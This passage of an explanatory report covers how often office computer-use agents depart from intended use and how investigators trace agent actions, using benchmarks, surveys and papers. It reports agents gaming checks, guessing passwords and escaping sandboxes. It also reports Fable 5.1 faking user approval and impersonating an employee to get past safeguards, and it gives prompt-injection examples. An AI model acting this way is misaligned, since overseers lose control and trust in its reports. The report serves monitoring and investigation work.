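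|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much the company used Cowork | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The employee's request | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The path of the connected folder | No | Yes | No | Yes, in the events |
| The script that renamed the files | No | Yes, possibly shortened | No | Yes |
| The email's recipient and text | No | Yes, possibly shortened | No | Yes |
| The contents of the invoices | No | No | No | Only text that Claude's tools returned |
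| Whether the employee approved each action | No | Yes | No | Yes, in the events |
| Screenshots, if Claude had used the screen | No | No | No | No |

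## How often do agents depart from intended use?

Nobody appears to have published a reliable figure for how often computer use agents depart from intended use in ordinary office work. Rates in 2026 tests range from under 0.1% to 100%, depending on the model, the situation and what counts as a departure. In two surveys sponsored by security vendors, nearly 60% of leaders said their company had had an AI-related incident or close call within a year, but neither survey's results separate agents from chatbots. A company that records its agents' sessions can get a better estimate by reading a random sample of the recordings.

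### Five causes

A departure can start with the employee, the agent or somebody outside the company.

| Cause | Office example |
|---|---|
| An employee misuses the agent on purpose | A salesman who is about to resign has the agent copy the client list to his private account. |
| An employee instructs the agent badly | A clerk asks the agent to "clear out" old suppliers, meaning to hide them from a menu. It deletes records that the company's rules require staff to keep. |
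| The agent errs | The agent sends a price quote to the wrong one of two customers called Martin. |
| The agent knowingly oversteps its task or rules | An employee asks for a figure from the payroll system. The agent reaches a login page and tries likely passwords. |
| An outsider steers the agent or takes it over | A job applicant's CV contains hidden text telling the agent to forward the other applications. Or a thief signs in with a stolen password and gives the agent tasks. |

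"Knowingly" here means only that the model had the rule in its input, or mentioned it in its reasoning, and acted against it anyway. If nobody gave the agent the rule, the same action is an error or the result of a bad instruction.

Researchers have tested agents fairly thoroughly for errors, overstepping and resistance to prompt injection, but there is much less evidence about how employees contribute to departures from intended use. Bad instructions could be a very common cause, since requests tend to be short. Benchmarks are poorly suited to measuring how often this happens, because their designers usually make sure each task has a right answer.

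### Errors on office tasks

OSWorld 2.0 tests computer use agents with 108 long tasks on a Linux desktop. The agent gets screenshots, a mouse, a keyboard and up to 500 actions per task. Claude Fable 5.1 met every requirement in 41.7% of the tasks and scored 77.9% with credit for partly completed ones, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the part of the benchmark that works offline, taking about 40 minutes per task, according to Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra*. The two companies' results aren't comparable, because they used different sets of tasks and Digitalic doesn't say whether OpenAI's score includes partial credit.

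Fable 5.1 failed the other 58% of tasks, but not every failure is a departure from intended use. An agent that enters the wrong amount in a form has done something the user didn't ask for, while one that gives up halfway through has only left the task unfinished. The benchmark counts both as failures, along with tasks in which Anthropic's own safeguards stopped the model. The tasks are also harder than much of what employees delegate, such as renaming files.

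AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, is closer to office work done through connectors. The agent works inside a simulated company with 47 applications, on tasks from sales, marketing, finance, human resources and similar departments. It has to follow the company's written policies and ignore planted distractions. Fable 5.1 completed 31.4% of these tasks correctly. The score doesn't distinguish between failures where the agent broke a policy and those where it merely failed to update a customer's record.

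Small errors added up in a test of 1,235 legal tasks, each with between 23 and 194 requirements. Fable 5.1 met 91% of the requirements on average, but it met all of them in only 19% of the tasks. If the misses had been random, that figure would have been at most about 11%, so the errors must have clustered in certain tasks. A company may find the same with its own agents. Newer models do better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, passed a related legal test at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2.

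An agent can also get a task right on one day and wrong on the next. The testing company Artificial Analysis has a benchmark of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, and GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of them correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. Its overall error rate is therefore between 7.5%, if it missed each of the remaining questions just once, and 37.5%, if it missed them every time. Even 7.5% would matter to an accounts department that asks for a few hundred such figures a month.

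### Agents that overstep

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking, which means passing a check without doing the task. For example, an office agent might type the expected total into a spreadsheet to clear a warning. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which also lists models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst. An employee who installs an unapproved agent may therefore be running one that cheats far more often than the approved one.

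Anthropic's own test of escapes from a sandbox is harsher. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox that it had deliberately weakened, and the model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The figure was 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. (Mythos is the same model as Fable with looser safeguards, and Anthropic restricts access to it.)

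That is a large improvement, but some of it may not carry over to office work. The outputs of Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 mentioned a possible test more often than those of any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic acknowledges makes the models' behaviour in real settings harder to predict. If a model behaves better on tasks that look like tests, it could misbehave more often in real work.

The most extreme result comes from a test in which models used the screen. Anthropic gave its models computer tasks that required a login but did not give them a password. All of its production models, including Mythos 5.1, tried to guess credentials or get them some other way in 100% of runs. In about 20% of runs, Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious workarounds.

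Anthropic traced this behaviour to training. A small share of the practice tasks had opened on a login page by mistake, and a model that guessed "admin" and "admin123" could get in and earn its reward. Anthropic audited its computer-use training environments and found that about half either rewarded some kind of hacking or made it possible. It removed the flawed ones from later training runs until it could fix them. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 will probably still try passwords if they reach a locked system, unless something else stops them.

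### Prompt injection and deliberate misuse

Prompt injections rarely succeed against the newest models. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios against a Fable 5.1 agent that worked through the screen, and two of the 2,800 attempts (0.07%) succeeded. The attacker could refine its attacks against the test scenarios themselves, which a real attacker usually can't do.

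Anthropic also tested Cowork's use of the browser, with ten injection attempts in each of 110 scenarios. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts (2.6%) on Fable 5.1 succeeded. None succeeded in auto mode, which checks what the model reads for injections and blocks dangerous actions. Customers can't run Cowork entirely without safeguards, so the 2.6% rate applies to the model, not the product. Anthropic didn't report a rate for Cowork with the injection checks alone, which is what employees get when auto mode is off.

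Red teamers developed the attacks behind the zero result against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so attacks developed against the current model might succeed more often. In a separate test of Fable 5.1 on programming tasks, the success rate depended heavily on the attacker. One version of Gray Swan's attacker succeeded in 9% of attempts, and a version with more training succeeded in 57% on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic's injection checks reduced the 57% to 13%. A safety filter had handed the request to an older model in most or nearly all of these runs, depending on the attacker, and every successful attack was on that older model.

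Other companies' models vary even more. iAfrica reports that in Gray Swan's tracker, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Deliberate misuse is harder to test. When Anthropic tested its models on 112 harmful computer tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse, Mythos 5.1 refused 86% and Opus 5 refused 94%. But much of the misuse that worries employers involves requests that look harmless. Copying a client list is an ordinary task, and the agent can't detect that the salesman requesting it plans to resign. Refusal rates also don't measure how many employees attempt misuse.

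### From a test to a workplace rate

Each of these tests puts the agent in a situation where it can go wrong. In an office, most sessions may never include such a situation. If *q* is the share of sessions in which the agent meets an opportunity to depart from intended use, and *c* is the chance that it takes the opportunity, then the workplace rate *r* is:

*r = q × c*

Tests measure how often an agent departs from intended use in a situation the testers set up. The rate in everyday use also depends on how often that situation arises. Suppose one session in 200 reaches a login page for which the agent has no password. If the agent always tries to guess the password, as in Anthropic's test, the rate is 0.5% of sessions. If it tries 3.1% of the time, the rate is about 0.016%. Nobody appears to have measured how often such situations arise in office work.

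The value of *c* also depends on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 has an 11% chance of cheating on CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Gray Swan's figure for the same model is 4.1%. The CheatBench figures for Grok (78%) and Gemini (75%) are also well above Gray Swan's, though the two tests may have used different versions of these models. Claude cheats much less than Grok or Gemini on both benchmarks, so they are more useful for choosing a product than for predicting how often it will misbehave.

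Mantas Mazeika, a CheatBench co-author, told IT Brew that a plain instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control. Agents might therefore cheat less in an office where employees set clear limits than in a test that leaves them out.

Gray Swan argues that agents have many opportunities to cheat each day in ordinary work, so even a low rate of cheating leads to frequent dishonest actions. If an agent had 100 opportunities and a 0.8% chance of cheating on each, it would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how many such opportunities agents actually have in office work.

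### Cases from real use

The best first-hand evidence from a workplace comes from Anthropic, which monitors its own staff's use of Claude. Its automated checks found Fable 5.1 getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The company's description of individual cases is unusually detailed:

- An employee had told Fable 5.1 to post a code review. When a second agent refused to post it without a direct order from the user, Fable 5.1 started another agent and wrote to it as if it were the employee. It claimed that the employee had written the comments personally, which was false. Auto mode blocked the command.
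- The system required the user's explicit approval before a deletion. Fable 5.1 got past the check with a quotation that it attributed to the user, who had never written it.
- Someone asked Fable 5.1 to count consecutive alerts that had received no human response. It reported that a user, whose name it had made up, had written "well done Claude!", and it reset the count.

In the first two cases, the model knowingly overstepped, while the third looks more like an error. Anthropic found no case in which the model pursued a goal of its own. It was trying to do what the user had asked.

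The 0.01% figure is a share of completions, not sessions. A completion is one response from the model, and an agent may need dozens for a single task. If each session has 50 completions and each incident occurs in a different session, 0.01% of completions is 0.5% of sessions. Anthropic's monitoring included test transcripts as well as its staff's real work, and the figure covers certain kinds of overstepping, not ordinary errors. Anthropic's employees also know the product much better than most office workers do.

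A wider collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents* by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 incidents in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions. METR took 24 from public documents, mostly Anthropic's system cards, and believes that most of these occurred in real use. Another 18 came from its own tests, and two came from companies that asked to remain anonymous. In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both exceeded its task and acted deceptively.

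In none of the 44 incidents did the agent effectively disable monitoring or erase evidence from its transcripts or logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. But METR could include only incidents that somebody had noticed, and an agent that successfully erased the evidence would be less likely to appear on the list. The list also can't show how often such incidents happen, because METR chose the most interesting cases from its tests and doesn't know how many sessions the public cases were drawn from.

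Some cases are hard to classify as departures from intended use. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, asked Claude Code to find out why a page had an unwanted scrollbar, then left his desk. When he came back, he saw his computer open a window in his usual Firefox browser and go to the page. He hadn't told the agent to use browser automation and hadn't thought it could. Looking at the page was a sensible way to do the job, and he might well have agreed if the agent had asked. But an employer that forbids agents to use browsers where staff are signed in would call it a departure.

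### What the surveys count as an incident

In Okta's March survey, 58% of the 292 executives said their organisation had experienced an AI-related security issue or close call in the previous 12 months. *The Hidden Risks of the Agentic Enterprise* (Peri, 2026), on the Cloud Security Alliance's website, gives the same figure, but it isn't a second source because Peri is an Okta executive describing the same survey. The Alliance's own figure of 82% is for discoveries of unknown agents, not incidents.

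Neon Cyber asked about confirmed incidents, a stricter standard. Of the 169 security and IT leaders it surveyed, 100 (59%) said their organisation had one in the past 12 months. About 60 of those incidents involved leaked data and about 40 involved credentials or API keys. Many could be an employee pasting a customer list into a chatbot, which may break the company's rules but doesn't involve an agent departing from its intended use.

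Neon Cyber also says that employees never reported 82% of the incidents they were involved in, so companies mostly learnt of incidents from their security software. A company with poor monitoring would confirm fewer incidents. In Okta's survey, 95% of executives were confident they could detect AI acting outside its intended scope, but Okta didn't test whether they could.

Even if every incident in these surveys had involved an agent, we couldn't work out the share of sessions affected from the share of companies affected unless we knew how many sessions each company ran. If every company ran 10,000 sessions a year, a departure in about one session in 11,500 would be enough for 58% of companies to have at least one. If every company ran 100 sessions, the rate would have to be about one in 115, which is a hundred times higher.

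### Estimating the rate from a sample

A company can avoid most of these problems by studying its own sessions. For example, a company with records of 100,000 sessions from the past quarter could pick 300 at random and give each one to a reviewer, along with the company's rules and any files or messages the agent changed or sent. The reviewer decides whether any action fell outside intended use and notes the likely cause. The sample must be random because reviewing only sessions that drew complaints would give far too high a rate.

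If 1% of all sessions contained a departure, the chance of finding none in 300 random sessions would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if the reviewers find no departures in 300 random sessions, the company can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes with no departures, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of sessions.

If a sample of 300 sessions contains no departures, the upper limit on the rate is still 1%, or 1,000 departures in 100,000 sessions. If the true number were 100, a sample of 300 would contain none of them about 74% of the time. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 sessions without a departure. At 15 minutes per session, reading those would take 750 hours, compared with 75 hours for 300.

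If the reviewers find three departures in 300 sessions, the best estimate of the departure rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%. This estimate is rough, but it would be better evidence about the company's own agents than any published test. The company could also read a larger share of the sessions in which an agent deleted files, sent messages or controlled the screen, as long as it corrects for the oversampling when calculating the overall rate.

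The calculation assumes that the reviewers recognise every departure. If they recognise only 80%, finding none in a sample of 300 puts the upper limit on the rate at about 1.2% instead of 1%. Misplaced clicks are especially easy to miss, because Claude's transcripts contain no screenshots. The estimate also goes out of date when the provider changes the model. The rate in Anthropic's sandbox test fell by about 85% between Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, and a future change could raise it.

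### How many alerts would be real

Reading samples won't catch most individual departures, so a company may also want software that checks every session and raises an alert when it detects one. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 sessions contain a departure, and the software flags 90% of those and 1% of the other 99,900. It would raise 1,089 alerts, 90 for real departures and 999 for sessions without one. About one alert in 12 would be real, and the software would miss ten departures.

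Departures are rare in this example, so even with a low false-alarm rate, false alarms far outnumber alerts about real departures. The table shows what happens if the company improves the software in different ways.

| Departures caught | False-alarm rate | Total alerts | Real departures among them | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 1,089 | 90 | 8% |
| 100% | 1% | 1,099 | 100 | 9% |
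| 90% | 0.1% | 190 | 90 | 47% |

Catching every departure would barely change the share of alerts that are real. Cutting false alarms to a tenth would make nearly half of all alerts real and, at ten minutes per alert, reduce the work from about 180 hours to 32. A security team that gets eleven false alarms for every real one may start closing alerts without reading them, and would then catch far fewer departures than the 90% on paper.

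The company also needs to measure how often its software raises false alarms and what share of departures it catches. It can estimate the false alarm rate by running the software on the 300 sessions that its reviewers have already read. The share of departures caught is harder to measure, because those sessions may contain none. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, faced a similar problem when it used an AI monitor to look for cheating in cybersecurity tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against cheating that people had identified. It still treats its results as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cases. A company could stage departures for such a check, but these may be easier to spot than real ones.

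The sample and the alerts both cover only sessions the company recorded. Suppose employees run another 50,000 sessions through personal accounts, and 1% of those contain a departure. That would be 500 departures, five times as many as in all the recorded sessions, and neither method would find any of them. The rate could well be higher in unrecorded sessions, because the company doesn't control which model employees use or how they set it up, and because anyone who plans to misuse an agent has a good reason to avoid company accounts.

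## Can an investigator tell who acted, and whether it was malice or error?

An investigator who has the full session transcript can often tell whether an agent made a change and what led to it. It is harder to establish whether the employee meant harm, and this usually takes evidence from outside the computer records. If the company kept only metadata, such as times, user names and tool names, most possible causes look the same.

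Suppose someone changes the bank details of a supplier, Hartley, in a company's finance application at 10:42 on a Tuesday. The login belongs to a clerk in accounts. On Friday the company pays £18,000 into the new account, and a week later Hartley asks where its money is. The clerk uses Cowork on a company laptop under an Enterprise plan, and Cowork can work in the Chrome window where she uses the finance application. The company had turned on the Compliance API and the full event stream before that Tuesday.

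### Four records of the same minute

The details vary by product, but the company would typically have the following.

| Record | What it would contain | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Finance application's log | The clerk's user name, the time, the old and new account numbers, the laptop's network address | Whether the clerk or her agent entered the number |
| Network log | Connections from the laptop to the finance application and to Anthropic | What passed over either connection |
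| EDR | Chrome and Claude Desktop running under the clerk's account | What happened inside the web page |
| Session transcript | The clerk's request, text that Claude read, its tool calls and replies | What was on the screen, and why the clerk made the request |

The new account number is the best link between these records. If it appears in one of Claude's tool calls just before 10:42, Claude almost certainly entered it. If the transcript covers that period but doesn't contain the number, the clerk probably typed it herself. But Claude could have copied the number from one window and pasted it into another, so that it never appeared as text, or the clerk could have been running a second agent on a personal account.

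The investigator needs the finance log as well, because the transcript may not show whether the application saved the change.

### Why the clerk and her agent look alike

The agent works in a browser where the clerk has already signed in to the finance application. The application checked her password that morning and accepts whatever the browser sends until she signs out. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a service that checks requests this way can often identify only the holder of the login.

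The laptop's network address doesn't help much either. According to Anthropic, Cowork's browser traffic comes from the laptop even when the user controls the session from elsewhere. The finance log would therefore show the same address whether the clerk was at her desk, she was on a train with her phone, or a thief had got into her Claude account.

Security software has little to flag. Canale and Soulis point out that EDR products look for malicious behaviour, whereas an agent uses its user's own rights to do what the user asked. Agents sometimes do things nobody asked for, but even then, Chrome saving a form in a finance application is normal behaviour, whoever filled in the form.

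A company could give each agent its own identity, so that the log would contain something like "clerk's agent", but many don't. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals, which the identity software company Aembit paid for and helped to write. Agents used a human user's identity at 31% of organisations and shared service accounts at 43% (respondents could choose several answers).

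Only 32% could "very clearly" distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. The report's summary says that the other 68% "cannot clearly distinguish" them. That overstates the result, because the 68% may include people who can tell them apart fairly well.

### The attribution gap and the 28% figure

Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for authenticated calls (those where the service has verified the login) that nobody can attribute to a task a human authorised. They argue that such a call is more dangerous than one without a valid login, because it passes every formal check. The change to Hartley's account fits the definition, because the finance log contains the clerk's name but nothing in it shows that she asked for the change.

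The paper cites a Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey to show how common the gap is. In it, 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a "human sponsor" across all environments. The Alliance surveyed 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. Strata Identity, which sells identity software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

The Alliance's press release gives the 28% as those who can reliably trace agent actions "to a human or system", whereas Strata Identity's *CSA SURVEY REPORT 2026* (2026) uses the phrase "human sponsor" next to the figure. A company that could trace the bank details change only to a particular laptop might count itself among the 28% under the Alliance's wording, so the share that can always trace actions to a person may be lower.

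Surapani and colleagues also infer that about three-quarters of deployments can't trace actions at all, which goes too far. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a further 46% of respondents can trace actions in some environments, 9% can't in any and 16% are unsure. The survey predates Cowork and asked about autonomous agents in general, many of which run on servers. It is decent evidence that complete tracing is uncommon, but it doesn't measure how well companies can trace agents on employees' laptops.

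Baron reports that 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the context or person that started them, but only 25% agreed strongly, which is close to the 28%.

### Telling an agent's input from a person's

If the finance application had recorded how the number was entered, the investigator might not need the transcript to find out who entered it. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website that recorded typing, scrolling and pointer movements. Seven browser agents and 56 students used it to book flights, shop and post on a forum.

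The students moved the pointer continuously across the page, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to each target. Several agents pasted their text. Anthropic's Chrome extension normally filled in a field without pressing any keys, and when the researchers told it to type, it left less than a millisecond between keystrokes.

A classifier trained on this behaviour could tell which agent was visiting, or that the visitor was human, with an F1 score of 0.9994. Using only browser traits, such as screen size and fonts, it scored 0.82. The behavioural score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 on a type of task it hadn't seen in training. Confusing one agent with another lowers these scores, so they may understate how well the classifier separates agents from people.

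Combining behaviour with browser traits kept the score on new tasks above 0.93, but that result wouldn't apply to the clerk, because she and her agent share one browser on one laptop. The students used their own computers and the agents used other machines, so their browser traits differed.

*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that sort visitors into humans and bots. Two of them classified 39.1% and 34.5% of Claude's sessions as human. With a third category for agents, the detectors caught every agent session, even when the researchers tried to disguise the sessions by replaying recorded human pointer movements.

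The human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while Claude filled in forms and read pages, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. The researchers trace the signal to the software Claude used to control the browser, and say it is "not evidence of agent reasoning". An agent that moves the computer's own pointer, as Codex does on Windows, may not produce the same signal. Nobody appears to have published an accuracy figure for agents that control the whole desktop.

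Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, could distinguish six web agents from people by their network, web request and browser traits, without watching their behaviour. Yet some of the same agents got past every anti-bot tool in the study, so a website that relies on such tools can miss them. Ordinary scripts can also be mistaken for agents, because they can use agent software to pose as them, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out.

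The main obstacle for an investigator is that somebody must have collected this data at the time. If the finance application stored only the old and new account numbers, the investigator has nothing to classify a week later. Even a perfect classifier would show only that software filled in the field, not who or what had asked for the change.

### Which evidence separates the five causes

Even if the transcript shows that Claude entered the number, the cause could be deliberate misuse, a bad instruction, an error by the agent, a knowing breach of limits or an outsider.

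*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) describes a method for finding where an agent's action came from. Gruber and Hilgert studied the agent OpenClaw by saving a copy of the computer's disk after each step and comparing the copies. The investigator traces an action back through the transcript to a user's message, a saved memory, a scheduled job or the agent's own reasoning, then classifies it as directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent itself, or indeterminate. This is a good place to begin, but the classification doesn't establish malice, because a directly instructed action can be honest or fraudulent.

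If the clerk stole the money, the most obvious evidence would be a prompt telling Claude to change Hartley's account to a number that appears in no letter, email or invoice. Even that isn't proof, since someone claiming to be from Hartley could have given her the number by phone. The new account holder's name is better evidence, and it has to come from the bank. A careful thief would avoid writing such a prompt. She could send a fake letter from Hartley to the accounts mailbox, ask Claude to deal with the morning's post, and leave a transcript in which she looks like a victim. The investigator would then need the mail server's records to trace the letter.

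A bad instruction is usually ambiguous. The company might have two suppliers called Hartley, and the clerk might have asked Claude to "update Hartley's details from the latest letter" without saying which. If Claude picked the wrong one, the £18,000 went to a real supplier that wasn't expecting it.

An error by the agent could send the money to the same account as a bad instruction, so the investigator has to compare the prompt with the letter. If the agent made an error, the prompt would name the right supplier and the letter would contain the right details, but Claude would have opened the wrong record. Replaying the task may also help, because an error becomes a much more likely explanation if Claude opens the wrong record in several of 20 attempts.

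To show that Claude knowingly overstepped, the investigator has to find the rule in the input Claude received before it acted, such as an instruction from the clerk to "list the changes but don't save any". Approval decisions are also useful evidence. If the clerk rejected the change at 10:40 and Claude made it through a different tool at 10:42, it was probably not an accident.

An outsider could have steered Claude through the post. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent forwards the request to a second agent that handles finance, without telling it that the task was only to read. The payment service receives a valid login and pays. In the Hartley case, the investigator would look for the instruction in whatever Claude had read. If it was in a PDF, the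 company would need the original file, because the transcript may contain only a placeholder, and if it was on a web page, the page may have changed since.

Whether a fake letter counts as a prompt injection depends on what the clerk asked Claude to do. If she asked only for a summary of the post and Claude changed the bank details, text in the letter had replaced her request. If she asked Claude to make any bank detail changes it found in the post, Claude did what she asked, and the mistake was her instruction, which let it act on letters nobody had checked.

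The outsider may instead have stolen the clerk's password, in which case timing and sign-in records matter most. A sign-in from an unfamiliar device shortly before the change would point to a thief. The clerk's absence from her desk at 10:42 would prove much less, because she could have started the task earlier, scheduled it or controlled it from her phone. The investigator should find out when somebody gave the instruction and from which device.

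### If the company kept only metadata

If the company had no transcripts and had left content out of its event stream, it would know only that the clerk submitted a prompt at 10:38, that Claude used the browser eleven times without a failure, and that someone approved the actions. Any of the five causes could have produced that record.

| Causes that look the same | What would separate them |
|---|---|
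| Deliberate misuse and a bad instruction | The wording of the prompt, and who owns the new account |
| A bad instruction and an agent's error | The prompt, compared with the letter |
| An agent's error and knowing overstepping | Whether the rule was in Claude's input |
| An agent's error and prompt injection | The text of the letter |
| Deliberate misuse and prompt injection | The prompt, and where the letter came from |

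Metadata can still rule out some explanations. If complete records contain no session on the clerk's managed account that morning, that account's agent didn't make the change.

If the clerk says the agent changed the account number, she may be telling the truth, because Claude could have followed a fake letter while she was away from her desk. But a dishonest clerk could have typed the number herself while Claude was renaming files in the background, then blamed the agent. In both cases, the metadata would show a change under the clerk's login during an agent session. A full transcript would count heavily against the dishonest clerk, because the account number wouldn't be in it. Without a transcript, the company can neither disprove a false story nor clear an innocent clerk, so it shouldn't treat the login as proof of guilt.

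An honest employee who used a personal account is in a worse position. She can show the company her chat history, but the company has no independent copy to check whether she deleted anything.

Companies differ about who is responsible when an agent does something unintended, even if everyone agrees that the agent did it. In Baron's survey, 28% of organisations hold the security or IT team responsible, 25% developers or engineers, and 18% the business or product owner. Only 6% hold the person who started the task responsible, and 15% are unsure.

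### What a full transcript can't settle

A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Claude's transcripts don't include its thinking, so the investigator has only its replies. OpenClaw stores whatever reasoning it receives, but Gruber and Hilgert found that providers such as Anthropic and Google return summaries, so investigators see "the partial view of that reasoning that the provider chose to emit". The summaries from one Google model were still detailed enough to be useful.

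A model's statements can also be untrue, like Claude's claim that an Anthropic employee had personally written a set of review comments. If the transcript contains "Updating Hartley's account as you asked", the investigator should check whether anybody did ask. Asking Claude a week later wouldn't settle this, because the model would write a new explanation based on whatever text it had at that point.

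Some messages that look like the employee's may have come from an agent. When OpenClaw's main agent hands part of a task to a second agent, the main agent's instructions appear in the second agent's transcript under the role "user". An investigator who read only that transcript could blame the employee for instructions the main agent wrote. The main agent's transcript contains the call that started the second agent, so the investigator should read the two together.

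Replaying an agent's session may not reproduce what happened originally. Gruber and Hilgert warn that identical inputs can leave different traces. The inputs are also hard to reproduce, because an agent's saved notes change over time and OpenClaw doesn't keep the complete text that the model received. The provider may also have replaced the model.

If 20 replays all went correctly, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The investigator would learn more by running the task 20 times with the suspicious letter and 20 times without it, in a test copy of the finance application. If Claude changed the account in 12 runs with the letter and in none without it, the letter probably caused the original change too.

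An approval doesn't prove that the clerk read the request. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many confirmations lead people to approve mechanically, and that a prompt such as "Allow this action?" gives them too little information. A useful prompt would show the old and new account numbers and the letter that the new one came from. The approval also shows only that someone using the clerk's session clicked the button, and that person could be a thief.

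The employee may not have clicked to approve an action. According to Anthropic, tasks on Enterprise plans that start in Cowork's side panel in Chrome begin in automatic mode, while most others begin with manual approval. For connectors that can change data, Cowork requests approval once per task by default, so one click may cover several changes.

### What an adequate record contains

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a record must contain before an auditor can defend a verdict. In the paper, a verdict has five parts, *V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)*, each of which depends on a different kind of evidence. The last column applies this scheme to the Hartley case.

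| Part of the verdict | What the record must support | In the Hartley case |
|---|---|---|
| *s*, the action | Reconstructing what the agent did | The supplier, the old and new account numbers, and the tool call that changed them |
| *c*, the context | Following the whole task, including retries and approvals | Any earlier attempt that a person or a control had blocked |
| *ν*, compliance | Deciding whether the action broke a rule | Whether a second person approved the new details, if the company requires that |
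| *r*, responsibility | Tracing the chain from the user to the service | The clerk, Claude, the browser tool and the finance application |
| *σ*, integrity | Showing that nobody altered the record | Protection against later edits, including by administrators |

The same final action can mean different things depending on its context. In the paper's example, an agent sends an email after querying customer records. The log omits that a policy check blocked an earlier version and that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the final email can't tell whether the agent was following the rules or working around them.

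If a rule depends on a field that is missing from all the relevant log entries, whether someone followed the rule is "undecidable", however many entries there are. For example, a company may require a second person to approve new bank details. If its log records "approved: yes" but not the approver's name, an investigator can't tell from it whether the clerk who changed the details also approved the change.

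The paper grades a record's integrity from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, each entry is linked to the one before it by a hash, a short code calculated from the contents, so an edit breaks the links that follow. At level 3, entries carry digital signatures that an outsider can verify. In the paper's test, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is too short a delay to justify going without such a record.

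Without such protection, an investigator can still detect tampering by comparing records. Gruber and Hilgert suggest looking for tool calls that appear in OpenClaw's log but not in its transcript. The investigator would have to act quickly, because OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours.

Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without this kind of record. Their argument is persuasive for rules a machine can check, such as "tool X requires prior user approval". But theft also depends on what the clerk knew and wanted, and a record could meet all five conditions without showing either. A company with poor logs might still solve the case if the bank named the clerk's brother as the owner of the new account.

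### Tracing an agent through its provider

If the agent ran on an account that the employer doesn't manage, the finance application has a record of the change and the AI provider has a record of the session, but neither can link its record to the other's. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to link them. Its example of the problem is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face was reconstructing the attack while OpenAI separately investigated odd behaviour in one of its own tests, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

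The proposal uses canaries, which are distinctive pieces of content that someone plants where the agent will read them. It works in four steps:

1. An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, secretly chooses some canaries, for example the reference code "RMA-7T4Q19".
2. It puts them in a message or web page that the agent is about to read, and notes when the agent reads it.
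3. It sends the canaries and a narrow time window to the provider.
4. The provider searches its logs for model calls that contain enough of them, and identifies the session and account.

Exact codes gave near-perfect detection in the researchers' tests when the agent's operator wasn't trying to hide. A malicious operator could use software to remove or reword anything unusual before it reaches the model. In those cases, the researchers use features of the content that the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of subject, layout and style on a web page. Removing those features also makes the agent worse at its task.

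The method would help an employer most when an employee or a thief uses a personal account. The provider could confirm that an agent on a particular account had read the Hartley page at 10:41. But somebody has to plant the canary before the agent reads the page, so the method can't help with last week's change unless the page already contained something unique. The provider also has to cooperate, and the protocol accepts requests only from authorised parties, so an ordinary employer might have to go through the police. No provider appears to offer employers such a search yet.

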